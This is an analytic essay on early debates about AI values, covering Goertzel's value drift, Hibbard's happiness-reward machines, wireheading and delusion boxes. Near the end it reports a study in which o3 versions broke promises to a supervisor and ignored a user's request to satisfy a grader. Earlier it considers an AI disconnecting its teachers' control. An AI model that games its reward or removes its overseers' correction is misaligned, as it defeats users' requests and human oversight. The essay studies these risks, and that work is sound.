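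Goertzel also called the dual network an "attractor" for complex systems, meaning an arrangement they tend to settle into wherever they start. If he is right, an AI that keeps rewriting itself will eventually arrange its values this way, so its designers should start with that arrangement. He offered no experiment or proof, and described the dual network as a hypothesis he had pieced together from several disciplines.

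### Easy values, hard values and the PleasureNode

Goertzel illustrated the scheme with Novamente, the AI system his company was building. Novamente had a PleasureNode, an object roughly equivalent to the signals that produce pleasure in a human brain. The system's simplest goal was to increase the PleasureNode's satisfaction. Doing this over the long term is difficult, and Goertzel expected the system to invent many subgoals with no obvious connection to pleasure.

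The programmers wired some values directly into the PleasureNode. Its satisfaction rose when the system created new patterns, held a diverse set of patterns, or preserved old patterns that had been valuable to it. Goertzel called these the easy values because a program can measure them mathematically before it has learned anything about the world.

Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, defined a pattern as a representation of something as something simpler. A process is a pattern in an object if it at least approximately produces the object and is simpler than the object. For example, the instruction "write 01 five hundred times" is a pattern in a string of a thousand digits that alternates between 0 and 1, because it produces the string and is much shorter. A thousand random digits would almost certainly have no such short instruction.

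Another easy value was the AGI's own health. Goertzel thought a mature AGI might not need this value, because it could work out that it had to stay in good condition to pursue its other values. But his team had found that early prototypes did need it. A prototype had to know immediately that using up all the available memory was bad, without deriving this from the good of the universe.

The hard values were about life and the happiness of other beings. A new AGI would have no concept of either, so programmers could not wire the PleasureNode to them. Goertzel considered compassion, which depends on these values, the key to getting AGIs to treat humans well. He proposed that teachers instill the values through training.

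### Teaching a machine to value human happiness

To teach Novamente to value human happiness, its teachers would first need to give it a way to recognize happy people. Human babies are born with brain circuits that help them read faces, but Novamente had nothing comparable, and Goertzel had put off work on sight and hearing for at least a couple of years. Once the system could see and hear well enough, its teachers would use a direct control to raise the PleasureNode's satisfaction when the system was around happy people. After many repetitions, Novamente would learn to value human happiness.

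Goertzel also considered waiting until the system had developed its own concept of human happiness and then wiring the PleasureNode to that. He thought this was less likely to work. Novamente stored most concepts as loose collections of many nodes and links, so the programmers would have trouble finding the right ones, and connecting them to the PleasureNode might change the concept. He also expected the system to undo this kind of tinkering when it later rewrote itself.

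Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, an SL4 post of 8 March, described how a machine might lose its idea of Friendliness. It could also lose its trained idea of happiness in the same way. Suppose the system makes a small mistake while rewriting itself and becomes slightly worse at judging whether people are happy. It then uses this poorer judgment to plan and check the next rewrite. Even if every version tries to preserve the value it inherited, after enough rewrites the system could be promoting something that its teachers would not recognize as happiness.

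This value drift could happen even if the system never changed the value directly. Goertzel argued that every concept in a mind gets its meaning from its relations to the others. If the system changed its idea of a person or a feeling, the meaning of "human happiness" would change too, even if the node with that label looked the same. He therefore doubted that giving the system an extra goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change would help much.

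Yudkowsky raised a different problem that December in an argument with Hibbard about machines that learn from reward. He had argued in 2001 that such a machine would protect the goals it has. He now pointed out that its reward machinery only alters those goals, so the machine will remove it once it can edit itself. By the same reasoning, Novamente might disconnect its teachers' control as soon as it could. Its idea of human happiness would then stay at whatever point the lessons had reached.

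That assumes the system pursues the things it has learned to value. If its goal is the PleasureNode's satisfaction itself, which is how Goertzel described its simplest goal, it could just set the node to its maximum and leave it there. Nothing in the wiring Goertzel described would prevent this. The system would then need neither happy people nor new patterns, so being abstract would not protect the easy values.

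### Would there be time for the lessons?

Training also takes time, and teachers would have to finish before the system became able to redesign itself. Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued on SL4 in June 2002 about how likely teachers were to finish in time. Yudkowsky expected an AI to understand source code well before it understood human language. He argued that code is all around the AI and easy to experiment with, while human language is "located in another galaxy by comparison". Goertzel expected the reverse. Most people can talk but cannot program, and he took this as a sign that programming requires more complicated reasoning.

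Goertzel was closer to the truth. Language models could hold a fluent conversation years before they could do much of the work of improving AI. They learn a good deal about human happiness from text before anyone trains them to behave in a particular way, and can often recognize from a few lines that someone is miserable. This largely removes the difficulty that put happiness on the hard list in 2002, which was that a young AI would have no concept of it. But a machine that recognizes happiness does not necessarily value it, and nobody has shown how to keep a trained value intact through repeated redesign.

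### Does drift correct itself?

In 2002 Yudkowsky was more afraid that an AI's goals would never change. In a February email, he wrote that without special design work, goals would be "absolutely stable", even if people considered them stupid or wrong. This was why he had designed his AI to accept corrections.

Goertzel thought nobody could predict from first principles how an AI's goal system would behave. In early May he compared goal systems to the weather. Meteorologists had relied on informal arguments about the weather's stability until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s, and Goertzel expected intuitions about AI goals to fail in the same way. He suggested that real study of the subject would have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. On 3 May Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong way to look at a Friendly AI, because it would be a mind that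 makes choices and tries to improve itself. He argued that anyone who saw only random drift would miss the forces that make the process more than random.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on those forces. Suppose each rewrite moves the AI's idea of happiness a distance *e* from what its teachers meant, always in the same direction. Suppose too that the AI corrects a fraction *c* of its accumulated error each time:

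error after the next rewrite = (1 − *c*) × current error + *e*

If each rewrite adds one unit of error (*e* = 1) and the AI corrects none of it, the error reaches 100 units after 100 rewrites and keeps growing. If the AI corrects a tenth of its error each time (*c* = 0.1), the error levels off at *e*/*c*, or 10 units. If it corrects only a hundredth, the error reaches about 63 units after 100 rewrites and eventually approaches 100. Drift is therefore not inevitable, even for an AI that makes a mistake in every rewrite. But in Goertzel's example, the mistake damaged the AI's ability to judge what is Friendly. Such damage would reduce *c* with each rewrite, and if *c* fell to zero, the error would grow without limit.

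An AI also needs an outside source of correction, because it cannot find the errors in its idea of happiness by checking that idea against itself. In March, Goertzel tentatively proposed keeping the AI in constant contact with friendly humans, since people who spend time together tend to keep using concepts in the same way. He admitted that he could not show this would work. Yudkowsky's remedy was closer to Goertzel's than his theory was, since it also relied on feedback from people. He said this could be as simple as a programmer pressing a yes/no button. His version had the advantage that the AI would count the programmer's answer as evidence, and so have a reason to heed it.

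Yudkowsky later gave drift a larger role. *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an AI, built by researchers with shallow insights, that improves itself haphazardly and may drift in the process. Once it is smart enough to guarantee the results of its changes, its values freeze. He thus accepted much of Goertzel's worry, at least for a badly designed AI, and added that the damage would be permanent. Goertzel had made little progress toward a proof by then. In August 2008, he announced on his blog a mathematical paper on what he now called "goal drift" and told readers not to be fooled by the equations into thinking he had proved anything (Goertzel, 2008).

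### Friendliness at the top

The drift argument applies to any value an AI has to learn. Goertzel had a separate argument against putting Friendliness at the top, which he seems to have come to late. In March he explained how Novamente could approximate Yudkowsky's design. The programmers would constantly send activation to a goal called MaximizeFriendliness and encourage the system to represent its other goals as subgoals of it. He doubted the result would be stable but did not say the arrangement itself was wrong.

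By May Goertzel was calling it "intrinsically unworkable". He argued that Yudkowsky had put being good to humans, a fairly concrete value, above more abstract and general ones, which inverted the order of the dual network. Goertzel believed that self-modification would push any mind toward the dual network, so he thought an AI built this way was virtually certain to overturn its values. He also thought a value centered on humans would be unnatural for a mind very different from a human one. He estimated the chance of such failures as extremely high and said Yudkowsky apparently considered it fairly low, but he acknowledged that no theory existed for calculating it.

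In *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, a reply posted to SL4 on 6 May, Yudkowsky (2002) objected that Goertzel had confused category structure with event structure. Category structure describes which concepts include others, as "animal" includes "dog". Event structure describes what leads to what. Goals belong to event structure because a subgoal is a step toward the goal above it, so one goal can be above another without being more abstract.

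Yudkowsky illustrated the difference in *Creating Friendly AI* with a person who always leaves for the airport 30 minutes early. The person is following an abstract rule, to leave a margin for error, which helps with almost any plan. But the rule is a subgoal, and it may serve a goal as concrete as attending one particular wedding.

Yudkowsky added that goals tend to center on what psychologists call basic-level categories, which are roughly the most abstract categories that a person can still picture and handle in a single way. People can picture a chair, for example, but not furniture in general. He thought much of what Friendliness involves would be at this level for humans, and might come to be at this level for an AI as it developed. Even if that did not happen, he saw no great difficulty in keeping very abstract goals stable, as long as the AI got feedback from experience and the abstract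 concepts had known links to concrete ones.

Yudkowsky's objection succeeds against Goertzel's main argument. A mind can classify humans as one kind of living thing and still care about other living things only because humans need them. How a mind organizes its concepts does not determine which things it values for their own sake, and Goertzel did not explain how its concepts would change its values.

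The claim about basic-level categories is less convincing, because nobody can picture Friendliness the way they picture a chair. Yudkowsky had written in *Creating Friendly AI* that twenty futurists asked how a perfectly Friendly AI would behave would give twenty answers. His own short summary was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he said was meant to make sense to other humans, not to an early AI. But his objection to Goertzel does not depend on the claim about categories.

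### Whether abstract values last longer

One can defend Goertzel's idea without the dual network. Hall's worry that an AI might outgrow its old concepts applies to "person" and "happiness". It applies less to a mathematical definition of a pattern, which does not depend on facts about the world that the AI might have misunderstood. This gives some reason to expect the easy values to keep their meaning longer than the hard ones.

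But the advantage comes from mathematical definition, which Goertzel treated as if it were the same as abstractness. He listed "life" as hard even though it is extremely abstract, and a computer's health as easy even though it is a fairly concrete matter of things like memory use. A program could measure all the values on his easy list.

Goertzel's evidence from human cultures also does not help his argument much. People do agree more about basic values than about particular rules, but two of the basic values he named, protecting children and valuing oneself, are not especially abstract. He traced both to evolution, and a shared biology is enough to explain why nearly everyone has them. An AI without that biology might have nothing similar to keep its values stable.

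The easy values were also less exact than they look. Goertzel wrote that turning his definition of pattern and related ideas into mathematics involved "a number of arbitrary decisions". For instance, someone has to choose how to measure simplicity and how closely a process must reproduce an object to count as a pattern in it. A self-modifying AI could change these choices and then find new patterns everywhere without doing anything its makers would consider creative. And since the system was to preserve patterns that had been valuable to it "in some way", it would have wide freedom to decide what to keep.

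### An AI that kept only the easy values

If Goertzel was right and an AI kept its easy values but lost the hard ones, it might still have a reason to preserve people. Humans constantly produce new music, languages and scientific theories, and a human brain is an enormously complicated set of patterns. An AI that valued diversity might not want to lose these things.

This would protect people only as long as nothing else produced more valuable patterns with the same land and energy. New patterns are easy to make. A short program can repeat each of the more than a million different blocks of 20 binary digits to make a different patterned string. A rule that gave more weight to variety or depth would exclude such trivial cases, but a powerful AI could probably meet a stricter rule faster than humans could. It could also preserve old patterns by keeping detailed records of people instead of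 the people themselves. If it did keep them alive, it would have no reason to care whether they were happy, because a miserable population might produce just as many new patterns.

Goertzel saw much of this danger. He wrote that an AGI could become superhumanly intelligent without ever learning to tell whether a human was happy, "let alone a mouse". It might care only about things like mathematics, weather data, astronomy and other AGIs, so he wanted teachers to train the hard values. Yet he gave those values only "a prayer of survival", and his dual network put them below the easy ones, which would do the least for humans. Even if both kinds survived, the system would presumably favor making patterns when that conflicted with making people happy.

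Goertzel later stopped ranking happiness below the creation of patterns. In 2015, a list of top-level goals for OpenCog on the IEET site included growth (the creation of new patterns) and continuity (the persistence of patterns over time), which closely resemble his easy values from 2002. The list also included joy (the pleasure of sentient beings across the universe) and choice (their ability to make decisions). Goertzel said the order was arbitrary and that each system would give the goals its own weights. A system that gave growth a large enough weight could therefore still sacrifice people's happiness to it.

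## Bill Hibbard's machines trained on human happiness

Bill Hibbard wanted to build a machine's whole motivation around human happiness, which Goertzel listed among several values and doubted that a machine would keep. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the journal *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that an intelligent machine's "primary, innate emotion" should be unconditional love for all humans.

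His plan relied on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward after it acts, and it gradually comes to favor the actions that have brought it the most reward.

Engineers would start with fairly simple machines that learned to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their source of reward. These machines would repeat what they had been doing if people were happy and stop if people were unhappy. They would also learn to predict people's happiness, much as trading programs predict prices, and count those predictions as rewards. A year later, Goertzel doubted that similar wiring would work for Novamente's PleasureNode.

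Like Hall and Yudkowsky, Hibbard rejected Asimov's laws because he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Unlike Hall, he wanted the machine to have no self-interest, since people would not understand its thoughts and so could not tell when it was putting its own interests ahead of theirs.

He also saw that maximizing average happiness would be dangerous. Suppose three people score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If the third person dies and drops out of the calculation, the average rises to 0.85. In his 2005 paper for the machine ethics symposium, Hibbard suggested counting the dead at the lowest possible score, which in this example would lower the average to about 0.57. He wanted the machine to value long-term life satisfaction over immediate pleasure. He also wanted it to concentrate on the least happy people, which was Rawls's rule and one that Hall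 had rejected. Hibbard admitted that the machine might then spend all its effort on people whom nothing could make happy. He had no rule to prevent this and hoped that a superintelligence would find a way to help them.

### The critique of May 2003

On 9 May 2003, Hibbard wrote to the AGI and SL4 mailing lists with four objections to the Singularity Institute's guidelines. Yudkowsky answered for the institute the next day.

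Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, complained first that the institute ignored politics. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable" and relied on the most advanced projects to attract researchers bright enough to make AI Friendly. Hibbard replied that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and that the owners, rather than the researchers, would choose values that suited them, such as profits for a company or military power for a government. He thought only a strong public movement could force the owners to protect everyone else's interests. He wanted a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, much as governments already regulated cars and household chemicals.

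Yudkowsky considered accidents a much bigger danger than selfish owners. He thought anyone who tried to make an AI serve a narrow group understood the problem so poorly that the AI would do something else. He therefore saw people who fought over an AI's values as "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He believed that anyone who did know how to give an AI human morality would not use that knowledge for something "so small and mean". He also doubted that rules could help, because he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them.

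In a reply on 11 May, Hibbard pointed out that government workers regulated nuclear power even though it was complicated. He agreed that democratic politics might fail to make AI safe, but thought AI was certain to be unsafe without it.

Hibbard was right about the owners, since companies with very expensive computers now build the strongest systems. Yudkowsky had a good argument about regulation, because an agency cannot enforce a standard that nobody knows how to meet. Hibbard's own requirement that machines love all humans had the same problem. But Yudkowsky gave no good reason to trust the character of anyone skilled enough to succeed. A company could understand AI very well and still want it to maximize profits.

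Hibbard also objected that the guidelines used words such as "valid", "good", and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, so programmers, or the AI itself, would have to decide what they meant. Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete. He said it would eventually have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information, and computations the AI knew how to perform.

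The institute's full definition of Friendliness had a related problem. To apply it, an AI had to know most humans well enough to separate what all their minds share from what varies between them. Hibbard argued that only a superintelligence could do this, so the programmers would have to choose the AI's values until it became one. Wealthy organizations could choose values that served their own interests. Yudkowsky answered that a young AI should stay out of the real world, and that if it had to act, it might as well do what the programmer said. He thus more or less conceded Hibbard's point that programmers would choose the early values.

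Finally, Hibbard thought the institute's model of intelligence was too narrow. It relied on Bayesian reasoning, or updating probabilities as evidence comes in, while he considered sensory experience and reinforcement learning fundamental. Yudkowsky replied that both emerge from Bayesian reasoning. Hibbard answered that learning came before reasoning in the evolution of brains. He accused the institute of trying to make AI safe by controlling its thoughts. He believed designers should make sure only that an AI learns and reasons accurately, and should handle safety entirely through its values.

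### Mannequins and smiley faces

If an AI's values come from reward, it matters a great deal exactly what earns the reward. On 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky argued that a machine could satisfy a definition of happiness based on faces, voices and body language by drugging everyone, or by replacing people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the machine would appear to work until it had the power to do either.

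Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would learn what human happiness involves, such as family, food, freedom and friends. Babies first love their mothers for simple things like warmth and milk, and these values later become part of a much richer understanding. He said he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. The example is less reassuring than he intended, because he obviously cared about his wife as well as the sound. A man who cared only about the sound might well consider replacing her.

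Yudkowsky returned to the idea in 2006 in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he used Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a powerful AI built this way would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused him of contradictory assumptions, since the AI was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human face.

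Hibbard also complained that the chapter compared his idea to a primitive neural network. In an often-repeated, possibly apocryphal story, the US Army trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, but it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard had never proposed using such a network, and in 2004 he had dropped hard-wired recognition from his proposal. In his newer design, one set of learning processes would keep learning to recognize humans and their happiness, rewarded by people's agreement. Another set would learn how to behave, rewarded by the happiness that the first set recognized.

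Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. On 6 June, he wrote that people imagine an AI reading its code and handing it back if it is wrong, but "The AI *is* the code". He argued that a young AI could not fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody would have reason to teach it that such faces did not count. By the time it could, it would be too late to correct it. Six days later, he added that a machine seeking people's agreement might settle for tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

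He explained the underlying problem with two sets of data. Suppose an AI learns from 15 pictures. Three show human smiles, which its teachers mark as good, and 12 show dogs, cats, boats and a car, which they mark as bad. The rule "smiling humans" fits all 15 pictures, but so does "anything shaped like a smile". After becoming superintelligent, the AI encounters 18 new things, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. Two of the 18 count as good under the rule its teachers intended, and five under the other rule. The AI can easily distinguish smiley faces from people, but more computing power would not help it decide whether that difference should matter, because nothing in the new data determines this.

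On 15 June, Hibbard answered that people constantly rely on shared classifications and nearly everyone agrees a smiley face is not a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. By then he had repudiated the hard-wired recognition in his 2001 column, and he objected to Yudkowsky's using it. Yudkowsky offered a footnote about the change and said he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct, except perhaps a standard piece of mathematics.

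Hibbard was mostly asking what the system could recognize, while Yudkowsky was mostly asking what it would be motivated to do. Hibbard's charge of contradiction would be fair if the system made smiley faces because it mistook them for people. But an AI could know that smiley faces are not people and still make them if its reward depended only on the shape of a smile.

Hibbard's later design would help with this particular mistake, because teachers who kept correcting the AI could add smiley faces to the bad examples as soon as it started making them. But they would have to notice each mistake while they could still correct it, and the AI might learn to get their agreement in ways they had not intended.

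### Knowing what people mean

In his 2014 paper "The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip", the AGI researcher Richard Loosemore continued this argument with a different example, an AI that is supposed to make humans happy and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, ignoring their protests. He thought the story was incoherent because a superintelligent machine would know that its programmers' definition of happiness was only an approximation and that its own reasoning could go wrong. If it reached a plan that contradicted nearly everything it knew about happiness, it should suspect a mistake.

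Loosemore argued that an AI that trusted its reasoning anyway would make similar mistakes about everything else, and would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. He called the assumption behind the story the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". In the kind of AI he favored, many weak constraints would together determine what a concept meant, so one faulty line of reasoning could not override the rest.

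The writer Rob Bensinger had already answered an earlier version of this argument in "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong. He agreed that a superintelligence could work out what its makers had meant, but argued that it would act on this knowledge only if they had given it that goal. The makers would need to get the goal right before the AI became too powerful to correct, so they could not leave the problem for the AI to solve.

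Bensinger's reply succeeds against Loosemore's claim that such an AI would be incompetent at everything. If a machine has a false belief about chemistry, its experiments will fail and give it a reason to correct the belief, but a goal that its makers regret need not make any of its plans fail. Loosemore's argument works better as advice to designers. An AI that treated its stated goal as evidence of what its makers wanted, as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2001, would have a reason to reconsider the drip, though a machine can be intelligent without being built this way.

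Today's language models can interpret much of what people mean before developers train their behavior, so that training can aim at a concept the model already has. The training may still teach the model to pursue something else.

### From reward to utility functions

Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, argued with Hibbard about the same issue in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). Hibbard wrote that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed but answered that "capability does not imply motivation".

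Hibbard then argued that every reasonable person considers human extinction the worst possible outcome, so any sensible way of combining people's values would rule it out. Muehlhauser replied that some people think extinction would be better than continued suffering, and that an AI could leave people alive in terrible conditions. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a technical solution, but he still worried more about AI that served a small group of rich and powerful people.

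By this time he had accepted that reward signals were a poor basis for an AI's motives. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described a "delusion box" in 2011, a device that lets an agent change what it observes. If the agent's utility depends on a reward that it observes, it can set the box to show the maximum and ignore the real world. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead:

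U(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × u(*h*, *z*)

Here *h* is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and *q* is the model of the world that best explains it. Each *z* is one way the hidden parts of the world might have developed, and u(*h*, *z*) is the value of that possibility, so the sum is an expected utility.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent gets 1 point if its action matches a hidden yes/no variable and 0 if it does not. Without useful information, its expected score is 0.5. If careful observation makes it 99% sure of the variable's value, its expected score rises to 0.99. The delusion box could show the agent anything, but the agent would know that it had turned the box on. It would then be less sure of the value, and its expected score would fall back toward 0.5, so it has a reason to leave the box alone.

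Hibbard based the idea on his own thinking. He believed his dogs were resting in the kitchen, though he could neither see nor hear them, and he cared whether they were actually happy, not whether he had a pleasant picture of them. He also proved, under some standard assumptions, that such an agent would not choose to change its utility function. The proof gave mathematical form to the argument Yudkowsky had illustrated with Gandhi.

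The design improves on the 2001 proposal because the agent's understanding of the world now affects what it values. But designers still have to describe the things they care about, and the agent has to match those descriptions to parts of the model it learns. Hibbard assumed that the agent would have a way to do this. If it matched "happy person" to the wrong part of its model, it could again value smiley faces instead of happy people.

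An agent could also still cheat deliberately by *wireheading*, which means tampering with its own source of reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example of a utility function that depends on the state of the world but still encourages wireheading. The function counts a state as good if the reward signal is high, so an agent with a perfectly accurate model would rig the signal. Hibbard argued privately that his functions were different in spirit. They may well be if designers make them depend on people's health instead of a measurement of it, but his formula does not require designers to do so.

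### A prize from the institute

In a second paper from 2012, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard tried to specify the human values that would guide an AI. He split the work between two agents. The first would learn a model of the world, including every person's values, without acting in it. Many safe AIs of roughly human ability would talk to people on its behalf. The second agent would then act, using the model's simulated people to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. It would give extra weight to improving the lives of people whose simulated versions gave low ratings.

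The ratings would reflect the values people held when the second agent started work. Suppose someone today would rate a life on a happiness drug at 0.1, but at 1 after taking the drug. An AI that used the later rating would gain by drugging that person, while Hibbard's would not. This answers one of Yudkowsky's 2003 objections well, provided the model of the person is accurate.

The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* reported that the paper had won Hibbard the institute's $1,000 Turing Prize at that year's AGI conference in Oxford, and announced him as a new research associate. In *Four Articles Added to Research Page* (2013), the institute, by then called MIRI, explained that Hibbard had written the paper before becoming an associate. But his dialogue with Muehlhauser had partly inspired it, and it built on one of the institute's own papers.

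He took less from machine ethics. In the prize paper, he observed that the 2005 symposium had focused almost exclusively on AI based on logic, while he worked on machines that learn. His next major work, the book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), listed MIRI among the affiliations on its title page. In it, he credited Yudkowsky with being "at the forefront" of warnings about AIs that pursue simple instructions with harmful results. He described his own design as "collectivist and intrusive", which went against his somewhat libertarian instincts, but he thought competing AIs might be more dangerous.

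Working with the institute did not change his mind about politics. In MIRI's *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he said that the largest risks from AI were political and that some regulation was inevitable. He expected large numbers of lawyers, with help from the AI systems themselves, to make the regulation very complicated.

Four years later, in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wrote that his prize paper had been "largely forgotten". He took some comfort from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which also proposed machines that are unsure what people want and learn it from their behavior. The resemblance does not show that Russell borrowed from him.

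### Reward-seeking in trained models

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training language models, so researchers can test whether a model that understands people's wishes will act on them. In much of this training, an automated grader scores the model's answers, and the scores serve as the reward, as recognized human happiness did in Hibbard's proposal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied whether models do what they think the grader rewards when users or developers want something else.

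They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, because a model told directly what the grader wanted might recognize a test. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task in which they could keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete the work. A large difference between the copies would mean that beliefs about the grader were affecting their behavior.

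The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On a range of coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party, and the method correctly identified that party. They warned that their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested, and that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could have affected the results. Finished models that have had safety training may also behave differently.

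In one transcript, which the researchers selected because it was striking, a user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that the grader rewarded even ones. It explicitly disregarded the request in order to satisfy the grader. The model had recognized what the user wanted, so the failure was one of motivation. Hibbard was right that capable AI would understand people very well, but understanding the user did not make this model do what the user asked.

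The results also support only part of what Yudkowsky said. He had called Hibbard's use of reinforcement "invariably fatal", but these models sided with the grader to different degrees depending on the task and the stage of training. His 2003 warning about a machine that only appears to work fits the results better. When the grader rewards what developers intend, a model that optimizes for the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the developers' goals. Højmark and colleagues argue that more varied training examples may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on those too.

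## Raising a machine in stages: Goertzel, Bugaj and Pitt

In 2002 Goertzel thought trained values had only a slim chance of surviving once an AI rewrote itself. Over the next ten years he came to trust training more, as long as it resembled a child's upbringing. He developed the idea with Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, a colleague at Novamente, and later with Joel Pitt, who worked on OpenCog. People would teach a young AGI by example, explanation and shared experience as well as by reward, and fit the lessons to what it could understand. The three hoped it would then find its values convincing enough to keep.

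### Five imperatives for people and machines

The plan started from the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. Bugaj and Goertzel (2007), in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, valued the rule mainly for its symmetry. Asimov's second law, which makes robots obey humans, lacks this symmetry, and they compared it to slavery. They wanted people to follow the same principles toward AGIs that AGIs followed toward people, partly out of fairness and partly because they expected early AGIs to learn by imitation. An AGI that learned this way would copy its teachers' selfishness and hypocrisy along with their lessons.

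Taken literally, the Golden Rule gives silly results. Parents who do not want their child to wipe their bottoms would have to leave the child's bottom unwiped. Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow, is more precise. But someone watching may be unable to guess the principle from the behavior, so it is a poor way to teach. Bugaj and Goertzel therefore proposed five imperatives for an agent to balance:

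1. **Imitability:** act so that you would want others to copy you in comparable situations.
2. **Comprehensibility:** act so that others can understand the principles behind your actions.
3. **Experiential groundedness:** do not expect an agent to follow a principle unless it has experienced or observed many examples of it.
4. **Categorical imperative:** act on principles that you would be happy to see as universal laws.
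5. **Logical coherence:** keep your principles roughly consistent with one another.

They admitted that nobody could satisfy all five at once. For instance, an adult who used only principles that everyone present understood would have to treat a two-year-old by principles the child understood. The right balance depended on the situation, and they left the AGI to learn it.

None of the five imperatives mentions anyone's welfare. A society of ruthless machines would satisfy them all if its members were happy for everyone to compete without mercy, understood one another perfectly, saw examples every day and had a consistent code, because they would be acting as they wanted others to act. The list is therefore better as advice to teachers than as a definition of good behavior, and an AGI raised on it would depend heavily on having teachers who were already decent.

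The main argument for giving an AGI an upbringing is experiential groundedness. Bugaj and Goertzel showed that a simple rule like "I will not harm humans" quickly needs many exceptions once one person attacks another. Even a carefully qualified version can be abused, since people who committed genocide have claimed to be protecting humanity. Bugaj and Goertzel concluded that ethical judgment cannot be separated from the rest of an agent's thinking and that abstract principles alone would probably not be enough, so an AGI would have to grow up sharing experiences with people.

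This takes time, so they considered how fast the AGI might develop. If its makers capped its intelligence near the human level, they could teach it much as they would a person. A slow rise beyond that level would also leave time for lessons. A hard takeoff would not, so the AGI would need its ethics before launch. Bugaj and Goertzel thought a fast-growing mind would "easily rationalize itself out of" rigid or simplistic rules, including a single "be nice" supergoal. They wanted developers to try out ethical training on a capped system first.

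Yudkowsky had already argued that an AI has no reason to rationalize its way out of its top goal unless it has some other motive. Bugaj and Goertzel did suggest one. They thought an AGI that people kept from growing might rebel like a "bratty or malicious teenager". But a machine would resent being held back only if its design or training had given it something like human resentment.

The capped trial is sensible, but it leaves out the situation they feared most, because a machine that behaves well while it is about as intelligent as its teachers has never had the chance to overpower them.

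### Four stages of ethical development

Goertzel and Bugaj added a sequence of stages in "Stages of Ethical Development in Artificial General Intelligence Systems", a paper for a workshop at AGI-08, the AGI community's 2008 conference. They drew on three psychologists. Jean Piaget had described how children move from handling concrete things to reasoning about abstractions. Lawrence Kohlberg had divided the development of moral reasoning into six stages, grouped into three levels. At the lowest level, people worry first about punishment and then about their own benefit (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, *Stages of Moral Development*, 2016). Carol Gilligan had objected that Kohlberg's focus on justice neglected care for particular people.

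The combined theory has four stages, which Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, set out in full.

| Stage | Kind of thinking it needs | How the system treats others |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Infantile to early concrete | Shows no consistent regard for their rights or feelings; empathy comes and goes |
| Conventional | Concrete | Grasps fairness, law and the Golden Rule; feels empathy mostly for those like itself |
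| Mature | Formal, meaning abstract | Works its principles into a coherent system; uses reason to extend empathy and to decide when to act on it |
| Enlightened | Reflexive, meaning able to examine and revise itself | Gives up moral certainty; distrusts its own intuitions; feels compassion for all sentient beings |

To leave the pre-ethical stage, a system needs a limited but working idea of what other minds know and want, so that it can compare its own conduct with theirs. To reach the mature stage, it must closely combine Kohlberg's reasoning about justice with Gilligan's empathy. The last stage, the reflexive one, requires it to reason about itself and be willing to change its deepest beliefs. Piaget's theory has no counterpart to this stage.

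In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt made the condition for maturity stricter by requiring a system to combine the kinds of ethics that go with six types of memory. They also described how OpenCog might acquire each kind.

| Memory | What it contributes | How OpenCog was to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic (past events) | Judging a case by similar earlier ones | A teacher gives feedback on its choices in ethical scenarios |
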